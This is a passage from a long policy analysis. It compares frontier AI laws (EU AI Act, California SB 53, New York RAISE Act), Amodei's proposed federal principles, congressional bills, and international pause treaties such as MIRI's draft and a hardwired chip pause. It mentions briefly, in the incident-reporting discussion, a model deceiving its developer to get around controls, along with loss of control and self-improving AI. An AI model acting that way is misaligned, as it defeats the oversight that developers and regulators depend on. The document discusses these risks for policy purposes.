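| Who must comply | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million |
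| Before release | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure its weights | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| After release | Keep assessing and reducing risks | Follow the framework, review it yearly, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Follow the framework and keep it up to date |
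| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | The Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
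| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement by the Commission from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. In his June essay, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and to report critical incidents.

SB 53 makes a company's safety framework legally binding. The company still writes the framework, but the state's attorney general can sue if the company does not follow it. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could still drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The fines are small for a frontier company. The maximum for one violation is a quarter of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging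 Face attack. By contrast, the EU's rule could mean a €1.5 billion fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. The theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in a security test, so a lawyer could argue that California's rule did not require a report. The European Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it hurts anyone.

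Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those certified would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Private certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but they would also compete for developers' business and might set weaker requirements to win it.

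### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and can test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the European market, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Before making such a request, it may negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.

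Before August, the Commission mainly prepared for enforcement. It published guidelines on which companies and models the rules cover, and accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send its preliminary findings to the company and hear the reply. Four months is a short time for that, so the number of fines so far would be weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

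The EU AI Act's strongest powers concern models on the market. The act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the rules. The European Commission counts a large pretraining run as the start of a model's life, so a company that plans to sell the model in Europe must already be assessing its risks by then. But the act gives the Commission no explicit power to order the company to stop the run.

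The Code goes further than the act. Its signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise comes closer to stopping training than anything else in these laws and codes, but each company judges its own risks.

The state laws do not authorize anyone to stop a model's training, internal use or release. In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

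### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes a federal law that would fill this gap. It has five parts.

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports. It would publish serious incidents and give the sensitive details to evaluators or regulators. Internal models matter because they can misbehave, or thieves can steal them, before the public has heard of them.
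2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also check whether attackers could steal the weights. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, officials could block its release, its training or its use inside the company. They would have to follow a defined procedure, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).
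3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would admit independent assessors and give them roughly an employee's access. They could come from the government or from firms that it licenses. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares the arrangement to bank supervision.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. The law would impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.
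5. Pacing by capability. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards that go with them. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei's plan to block "the training or deployment of models" that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The testing rule and the pacing rule both allow officials to stop a training run, but on different grounds. The testing rule requires them to find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, while the pacing rule requires them to find only that it has passed a threshold and lacks the required safeguards. Suppose a model is good enough at hacking to pass the cybersecurity threshold but has never attacked anyone, and its developer has not protected the weights well enough. Officials might struggle to prove that the model is dangerous, but under the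 pacing rule they could still halt further training until the developer secured the weights.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination something close to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. He notes that in September Amodei was still considering limiting research compute instead. Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. The choice also matters to chipmakers, because a compute cap would directly reduce demand for their products.

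The proposal goes well beyond what Anthropic wanted in June, when Amodei asked only for a power to block releases, limited to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The table compares the powers that officials have, or would have, over a model they consider too dangerous.

| Law or proposal | Block a release | Block internal use | Block training |
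|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No explicit power | No explicit power |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The extension responds to the danger that worries Amodei most, which is that AI models might begin to build their own successors. This would happen inside the company, so a regulator who can act only at release would intervene too late.

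Much of the plan is unwritten. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for the capability thresholds. The agency would have to decide how to measure a model's abilities and what counts as adequate safety, the same questions that make perplexity limits and safety cases contentious. Depending on how strict the agency was, the pacing rule could have no effect or amount to a pause. Critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) say the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, but that would depend mostly on where the agency set the thresholds.

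### Slowing down only if a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues to slow automated AI research only if it became a severe risk. Researchers and officials would set a threshold, such as a certain speed of progress, for each dangerous kind of research. If a company crossed one, the government would offer it incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers and building new applications, or into research that makes AI safer or helps society withstand it.

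IFP chose a conditional plan because the evidence is mixed. It finds good support for the claim that AI is taking over AI research, including a simple forecast by METR that AI will do more than 99% of the tasks in that research by 2032. It is less sure that this makes AI improve faster. In Anthropic's own tests, its Mythos models were on a steeper trend than before, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Even complete automation might only keep progress at its current rate if companies ran short of data, or if gains in mathematics and coding did not carry over to messier work.

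The thresholds could allow progress much faster than today's. Claude Mythos brought a sudden jump in hacking ability, and the plan is meant only to keep jumps of that size from happening every day.

In the meantime, IFP wants measures that would be useful even if the danger never appears. These should focus on irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and avoid penalising cautious companies or creating a regulator that officials could easily misuse. IFP proposes that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

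People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen and people who expect it could both accept this plan, because it costs little if nobody crosses the thresholds. But IFP has not yet set the thresholds or chosen the incentives. The incentives would have to be large, because a company that had automated its research might be months from a decisive lead, which would be worth more than most tax credits. Amodei's plan is also conditional, but it relies on an order that a company cannot refuse.

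Timing is another difficulty, and IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to respond if progress stayed exponential. If Congress set the thresholds now but left the response for later, it could spend a year debating while the research it was worried about continued. The plan would work best if one statute set both the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them.

### Bills in Congress

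Congress is considering several far-reaching bills but has passed none. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. It would fine violators at least $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

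Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that goes further, which Common Dreams describes as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. To stop such a model before it exists, a regulator would need to predict its abilities from a smaller model or from the plans for a training run. Researchers can forecast average performance fairly well this way, but specific abilities often surprise them.

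These bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, and some senators want a special committee on AI. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and President Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

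In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) hopes the veto will lead a Congress that wants strict rules to compromise on light ones with a president who wants few. Such a compromise might include a federal transparency law modelled on SB 53, but probably not a power to block training, unless another serious incident changed the president's mind.

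### Whether federal law should override the states

Any federal bill also has to settle whether it preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour limit if the federal law were a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, but not if it were a ceiling.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that AI companies sell the same models everywhere and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. The argument is stronger for ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring or advertising, where state rules can conflict, than for the frontier laws in California and New York. Those laws require similar documents from the same few companies, and a company can satisfy both by meeting whichever reporting deadline is shorter. But if several states adopted Amodei's principles separately, one might allow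 a training run that another had blocked, in which case a single national decision would make more sense.

So far, supporters of preemption have offered little in exchange for it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill that contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so preemption still requires an act of Congress.

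*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei now wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas. But Diario TI cites a TechCrunch report that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive's essays propose. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have been ready to accept the loss of state laws in exchange for a federal one. The legislative text it supports in 2027 will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

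thezvi would allow preemption only for the exact subjects that a federal law covers. This is a sensible compromise while federal law is weak, because a broad ceiling would freeze the rules at whatever Congress managed to pass. If Congress later created an agency that could block training, the case for leaving the same decision to the states as well would be much weaker.

### Whether liability could replace regulation

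Opponents of new rules, such as Sacks, would rely on developers' fear of lawsuits. Courts can respond to dangers that no regulator or legislator predicted. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would strengthen the legal pressure on developers by treating AI systems as products and letting injured people sue developers in federal court.

Liability works best when the company can pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society would gain if the company spent anything up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $13 billion. If removing the risk cost $50 billion, a company that considered only its legal exposure would not pay for it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap,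 but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

A victim also has to prove who caused the harm. If an AI agent empties someone's bank account, the victim may not know which company's model was responsible. Regulation can help because incident reports and audits give victims evidence, and courts can judge a company's conduct against a written safety standard.

thezvi quotes Amodei's position that the country needs regulation "*in addition to* existing product liability rules, not either alone". A company that obeyed the regulations would still be responsible for damage that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. SB 813 makes the opposite trade, since certification would make a developer harder to sue. Some legal protection may be a fair price for persuading companies to join a voluntary scheme, but there is much less reason to offer it when the rules are compulsory.

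### Legal authority and the danger of abuse

Few, if any, laws today would let an official block a training run. CAISI, the agency Amodei suggests for setting thresholds, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate companies. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

Other agencies would take a legal risk by trying to stretch an older law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. These cases are a good reason for Congress to create the power by statute, as Amodei proposes, and give no reason to doubt that it could.

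The government has already restricted a frontier company in another way. In June 2026 the White House made Anthropic disable new frontier models after an abrupt export ban, according to *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy set off the events. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes mounting criticism of the White House's push for limits.

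Export law is badly suited to this job. It controls what foreigners may receive, so it does not clearly cover a model that a company trains and uses only in the United States with American staff. It also exempts most decisions from the procedures and court review that usually restrain federal agencies. Critics who fear a government kill switch should compare Amodei's plan with the powers officials already use, as well as with having no such power. A statute that required notice, evidence and written reasons would give companies more protection than they had in June.

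Those protections might not be enough. A company whose rivals are only a few months behind could lose its lead if an unjustified order delayed it by 90 days, even if a court later overturned the order. Officials could also favour a company by approving its weak safeguards, and its rivals might never find out. A statute could reduce both risks by setting short deadlines for decisions, allowing quick appeals, and requiring the agency to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

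Amodei's newer plan makes these safeguards more important than they were in June. His earlier proposal limited the power to four named dangers. According to the summary in Hot Air, the November version adds "other national-security risks", and the pacing rule applies even when a model poses no imminent danger. Officials need some room to deal with unforeseen dangers, but governments have often stretched the meaning of "national security".

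### Whether legislation can keep up

Laws also take a long time to become enforceable. The table shows how long this took, or will have taken, for three laws, and how much the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow in that time if that length doubled every seven months.

| Law | First proposed | Enforceable | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 times |
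| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 9 times |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | More than 500 times |

The European case is the most extreme partly because the Commission's first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, after such models had become important. A government that starts from the California text could move faster. But a federal bill that took as long as SB 53 to go from introduction to enforcement would take effect around January 2028 at the earliest. Some people in the industry expect AI to be building its own successors before then.

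In September, Amodei proposed that companies set standards together while legislators work, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He added that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and competition law is an obstacle to these. Legislators can also save time by writing the powers into the statute and leaving the technical thresholds to an agency. The waiting period needs the least preparation of his five principles, because a regulator can enforce it by date once the law defines which models it covers. Capability thresholds would need months of technical work after the law passed.

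### Fixed costs and the incumbents

Critics of regulation often argue that it protects large companies. If a law costs every company $10 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion.

How much this matters depends on the thresholds. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those above 10²⁵ operations, when today's frontier models take about 10²⁷. Fithian's estimate of 290 to 430 million chip-hours for GPT-6 Astra supports the 10²⁷ figure, since it comes to between 1.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations if each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes only 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $8 million at an assumed $3 an hour, which many start-ups could afford.

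The framework that Anthropic published in June used a financial test as well as a compute threshold. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with an $8 million training run would be exempt. The government would review the thresholds every year and eventually replace compute with a measure of capability. The critic's objection would be serious if Anthropic's later bill left out the revenue and spending tests. It applies more strongly to the EU's rules, which have no revenue test, although the Commission can remove a model from the systemic-risk group if its provider shows that it does not belong there.

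A revenue test mainly burdens companies just above the threshold. A developer that earns $600 million would have to publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator, just like a company a hundred times its size. Legislators could phase in the more expensive duties as revenue grows. They would have less reason to relax the security rules, because a model stolen from a small company is as dangerous as one stolen from a large company.

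## Treaties that would halt or slow frontier training

An American law cannot stop a training run in China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Several groups have therefore designed agreements between states.

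A draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, would halt progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, possibly for decades. In October 2026 more than two dozen academics proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, achieved by changing the kind of chip factories make. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, would slow development and stop it only at certain points. Amodei wants to begin with much smaller agreements, so the table covers only the other three.

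| | MIRI agreement | Hardwired pause | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties needed | United States and China, then nearly every other country | United States and China, preferably others | United States and China, then the rest of the world |
| What it restricts | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters, research towards superintelligence | Chips that can train frontier models | Secret research, training outside audited data centres |
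| What stays legal | Existing models, small training runs, exempt uses such as driverless cars | Approved existing models, supervised research sites | Existing models; open training after the first halt |
| Who runs it | A US–China council and a technical body | Governments, through their control of chip supplies | Each government polices its own companies under joint rules |
| Response to a breach | Diplomacy and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | The others stop cooperating | Seizure or destruction of data centres |
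| When it ends | When alignment methods have worked for years and controls on misuse are strong | After about ten years | The scenario restarts development in 2040 |

### MIRI's limits on training, chips and research

A 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would be justified even if the chance of extinction were only 10%, since nuclear power regulators demand strict precautions against far smaller risks.

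The draft treaty sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval in advance.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- For models that already exist when the treaty starts, further training above 10²³ is illegal.

The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and GPT-6 Astra probably took about 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, because developers have released many of the weights and can't recall them, but large-scale retraining would be illegal. Scher and his colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They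 point out that arms treaties have also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

To train a model in the middle band, a developer would submit all its code and data and an estimate of the number of operations the training would use. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if its behaviour looked worrying.

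To prevent developers from training in secret, the treaty would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored site. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even at full speed, 16 of them would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if they were networked to work together. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and start monitoring them. A large data centre could keep its location and owner, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely.

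Under the draft treaty, the council of the United States and China could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's AI chips, poses a diplomatic problem because China claims it. The draft's solution follows a precedent from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has not joined that treaty but accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

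If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, countries could "disrupt, slow, or impede" it by other means. The draft mentions disabling data centres, which it argues would usually do little collateral damage. This suggests that physical attack is the last resort.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate continues, a training run at a fixed limit in five years will match a run today that uses 3⁵ = 243 times as many operations. If methods improved sixfold each year instead, the figure would be 6⁵, or about 7,800. At that rate, a company could legally train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra within four years, compared with a little over six years at the threefold rate.

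The limit on unmonitored chips weakens too. The table shows how long 16 H100s at full speed would take to produce a model of a given ability.

| Operations needed with today's methods | Today | After 5 years, 3× a year | After 5 years, 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the treaty's limit) | 2 years | 3 days | 2 hours |
| 10²⁷ (roughly GPT-6 Astra) | 2,000 years | 8 years | 3 months |

To keep the same protection, the technical body would have to divide the permitted cluster size by three every year. After two years, the limit would be fewer than two H100s. MIRI's researchers concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent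 to roughly two years of progress.

This is why the MIRI treaty bans research into better general methods, though its designers dislike the measure. They hope to keep it narrow and think it could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The ban need not be perfect. If it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the fixed limit would allow about eight times as much after five years instead of 243 times, and the technical body could lower the limit to compensate. Even without a research ban, progress would probably slow once large experiments became illegal.

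Secret research is the weak point. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that controls on monitored chips cannot stop someone from finding better algorithms in a hidden data centre and using them to train a model there. If a ban led researchers to work in secret, the treaty's technical body could also have an outdated idea of how much compute was dangerous. The approved runs in the middle band would help a little, because inspectors could see whether the models were better than expected.

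### The hardwired pause

The MIRI treaty would keep training chips in working order and rely on inspectors to monitor their use. Scher and colleagues accept the drawback that a government that expelled the inspectors could start training quickly. If countries instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

The danger grows if factories keep producing chips during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that compute increases even if everyone complies, so a country that secretly resumes training can reach the level where the frontier was paused sooner. If a country's stock of chips doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and a training run that once required the whole stock for four months would take less than four days.

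In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday explained that under the hardwired pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and produce "inference-only" chips instead.

#### Why a chip can run a model but not train one

To answer a request, which is called inference, a chip only has to read the model's weights and combine them with the user's data. To correct the weights during training, it must also store intermediate results and work backwards through them to find how each weight contributed to the error. A designer can restrict the operations these extra steps need and make the chip better at inference.

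The most drastic design builds one model's weights permanently into the chip's circuits, so that no software can alter them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes one such chip that already exists, the Taalas HC1, and credits it with ten times the performance of a graphics processor, the chip used for most AI work today. Such a chip is a poor investment while a better model comes out every few months. A pause would remove that problem, but would also give the chips' owners a reason to want the pause to last, since a new model would make their hardware obsolete.

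Less drastic designs would be easier to defeat. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, mainly through software, and by the following year miners had found a way around the limit. A chip without the necessary circuits would be much harder to convert, but a government has far more money and expertise than a group of miners.

#### Where the supply chain narrows

ASML and Zeiss are among the few companies that supply the essential machines and parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could halt AI chip production altogether if they had to, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory capable of making frontier chips. Smuggling the machines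 would also be difficult. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that a single advanced lithography system fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

Controls on new chips would not cover existing ones, so governments would have to register those, check that nobody was training on them, and retire them as inference-only chips became available. Fithian thinks governments could find the vast majority of existing chips, because companies that buy expensive equipment report it to the tax authorities to claim deductions. Until the old chips were gone, a hardwired pause would depend on monitoring as much as the MIRI treaty does.

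#### How long it could last

At the start of the pause, it would be hard to hide a training run like GPT-6 Astra's, which used more than 100,000 chips. But if training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after ten years someone could train an equally capable model in the same time with two chips (100,000 / 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7). This is an extreme extrapolation, because researchers with few training chips would find improvements more slowly. Still, a ten-year pause cannot rely on training runs remaining as large and hard to hide as they are today. Eichengreen and colleagues accept this, and say the pause could last a decade or longer depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

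The English version of the same article, published by Mint, suggests "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training chips for declared and open work under international control. These would preserve some useful science, but they could also produce the more efficient methods that shorten the pause, unless their operators excluded such research.

The article argues that states would keep their word because they are in a repeated game, where a country caught cheating loses the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose that the remaining years of the agreement are worth *V* to a country, that a successful secret project would bring it an extra *G*, and that other countries would detect the project with probability *q*. The country does better by complying if *q* × *V* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *G*, or equivalently if *q* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *V*).

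If each year of the pause is worth 1 and *G* is 10, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating at the start, when ten years remain. In the last year, *V* is only 1 and the chance of detection must be above 91%. A fixed end date therefore makes cheating more tempting as it approaches, a problem the MIRI treaty avoids by ending only when certain conditions hold. If *G* is 1,000 because superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, the chance of detection must be above 99% even at the start. Cooperation is easier when a government thinks that secretly building superintelligence would endanger its own country as much as its rivals, because *G* is then small or negative.

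### Plan A: a slowdown in the open

The AI Futures Project doubts that any complete halt would last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down after about thirty years, and the group thinks a full pause on AI would plausibly collapse into a new race within a decade or so. A longer pause also gives secret projects more time. Plan A would therefore use the years of cooperation to develop AI slowly, while each side monitors the other.

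The scenario begins with a deal between the United States and China in 2029. Both countries declare their compute, and all new training runs stop while negotiators settle the rules. Training then resumes, but only in audited data centres and under what the group calls Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. If one government objects to a line of research, the two discuss it and may agree to ban it. Companies keep the weights of their best models secret, since a covert project could use them and terrorists could remove their safeguards. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two governments halt development again in 2035, when models have reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The AI Futures Project would expect the step from such models to superintelligence to take two months at full speed.

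To discourage either country from breaking the deal, Plan A would also have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese chips, but China would destroy the chips first. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's designers, grants that building these data centres is wise only if fast progress brings large safety benefits, inspectors can reliably check what the chips are doing, and the chips would really be destroyed.

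The last condition is the hardest to believe, because a government would have to destroy its most valuable computers just when it most feared falling behind. It might delay in the hope of rescuing the deal, or look for a way to protect the chips in advance. Even if it did destroy them, everyone would still have the published algorithms.

Publication both eases and worsens the problem of algorithmic progress. Governments would see each improvement as it happened and could adjust the rules instead of relying on an outdated compute limit. But anyone with hidden chips would get the improvements too. Plan A's main protection against a secret project is that legal research would continue with far more compute and stay ahead.

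The group would prefer a full pause if a deal looked stable and training stronger models early on added little to safety. It would prefer Plan A if the deal were fragile and stronger models were both safe and useful for alignment research. Scher and colleagues raise a serious objection to relying on such models: the first ones may not be clever enough to solve alignment, and any that are clever enough may already be dangerous. The 2035 halt assumes that there is a level between the two, at which models are very useful but people can still control them. Such a level may exist, but no one has shown that it does or that it coincides with human expertise. Lifland now says either plan would be an acceptable result of negotiations with China.

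### Amodei's smaller agreements

Amodei would start with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which the US and Chinese governments might both already want. Before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September, Amodei said he hoped they would agree to one. The blog post *Silly* (2026) quotes him as saying that a longer-term aim would be "working together to put a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", which he expected to be very difficult because of AI's military value. He rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. But he wrote in his November essay, as Lifland quotes it, that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop".

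The first agreement would not slow any training and would add little to existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids both countries to develop such weapons by any method. The blogger calls the idea "national suicide", arguing that AI work takes place behind firewalls and nobody could detect a violation, whereas even 1950s technology could detect a nuclear test. This is a fair objection to relying on the ban to stop a secret state programme, since the Soviet Union ran an enormous one after joining the convention.

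The ban could be more useful against terrorists, whom both governments fear. Washington and Beijing could each require their companies to block dangerous biological requests, and each could check the other's public models by questioning them, so neither would have to reveal its military research. This would be a modest achievement, but it would give officials on both sides some practice in testing models together.

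A treaty to limit the pace of frontier AI development would be a much larger undertaking. A limit on compute would constrain capabilities less as algorithms improved, and a limit on capabilities would need tests that neither country could manipulate.

According to Homeland Security News Wire, Amodei's plan also includes strict limits on exports of AI chips. The limits would help the United States keep the lead that slowing down would use up. They also give Beijing a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is another way of holding China back.

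### Who would stay ahead

A country may agree that AI is dangerous and still refuse a deal that leaves its rival stronger. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

This objection applies most strongly to the hardwired pause, which would freeze the world's models for ten years while American companies own the best ones. China might accept the pause more easily if Chinese companies could also run the best approved models, but American companies would have to agree to this or their government would have to force them. The Mint article warns that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevented it.

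The MIRI treaty would let American companies keep their existing models too, although MIRI admits that the United States would give up its lead. An advantage in chips and engineers matters much less when no one may train a larger model. Plan A offers China the most because American companies would publish their algorithms, which would also make it the hardest proposal to get Washington to accept.

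A country that is behind can still gain from an agreement. The United States has more compute, and if AI comes to do most AI research, that advantage could grow quickly. A freeze would stop the gap from widening. But this argument would persuade only a government that expects rapid self-improvement. Chan reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies think this is still a long way off, and that policymakers seem to agree. They are trying to narrow the gap and are more worried about social instability and political content. From that point of view, a pause would take away China's chance to catch up and protect it from a danger it doesn't expect to face soon. Negotiators may therefore have to agree on how soon rapid self-improvement is likely before they can agree to limit training.

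### What the nuclear treaty suggests

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Demis Hassabis, has called for an AI equivalent. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, replies that there were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified the treaty and that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since. It argues that American allies mostly stayed non-nuclear because the United States promised to defend them.

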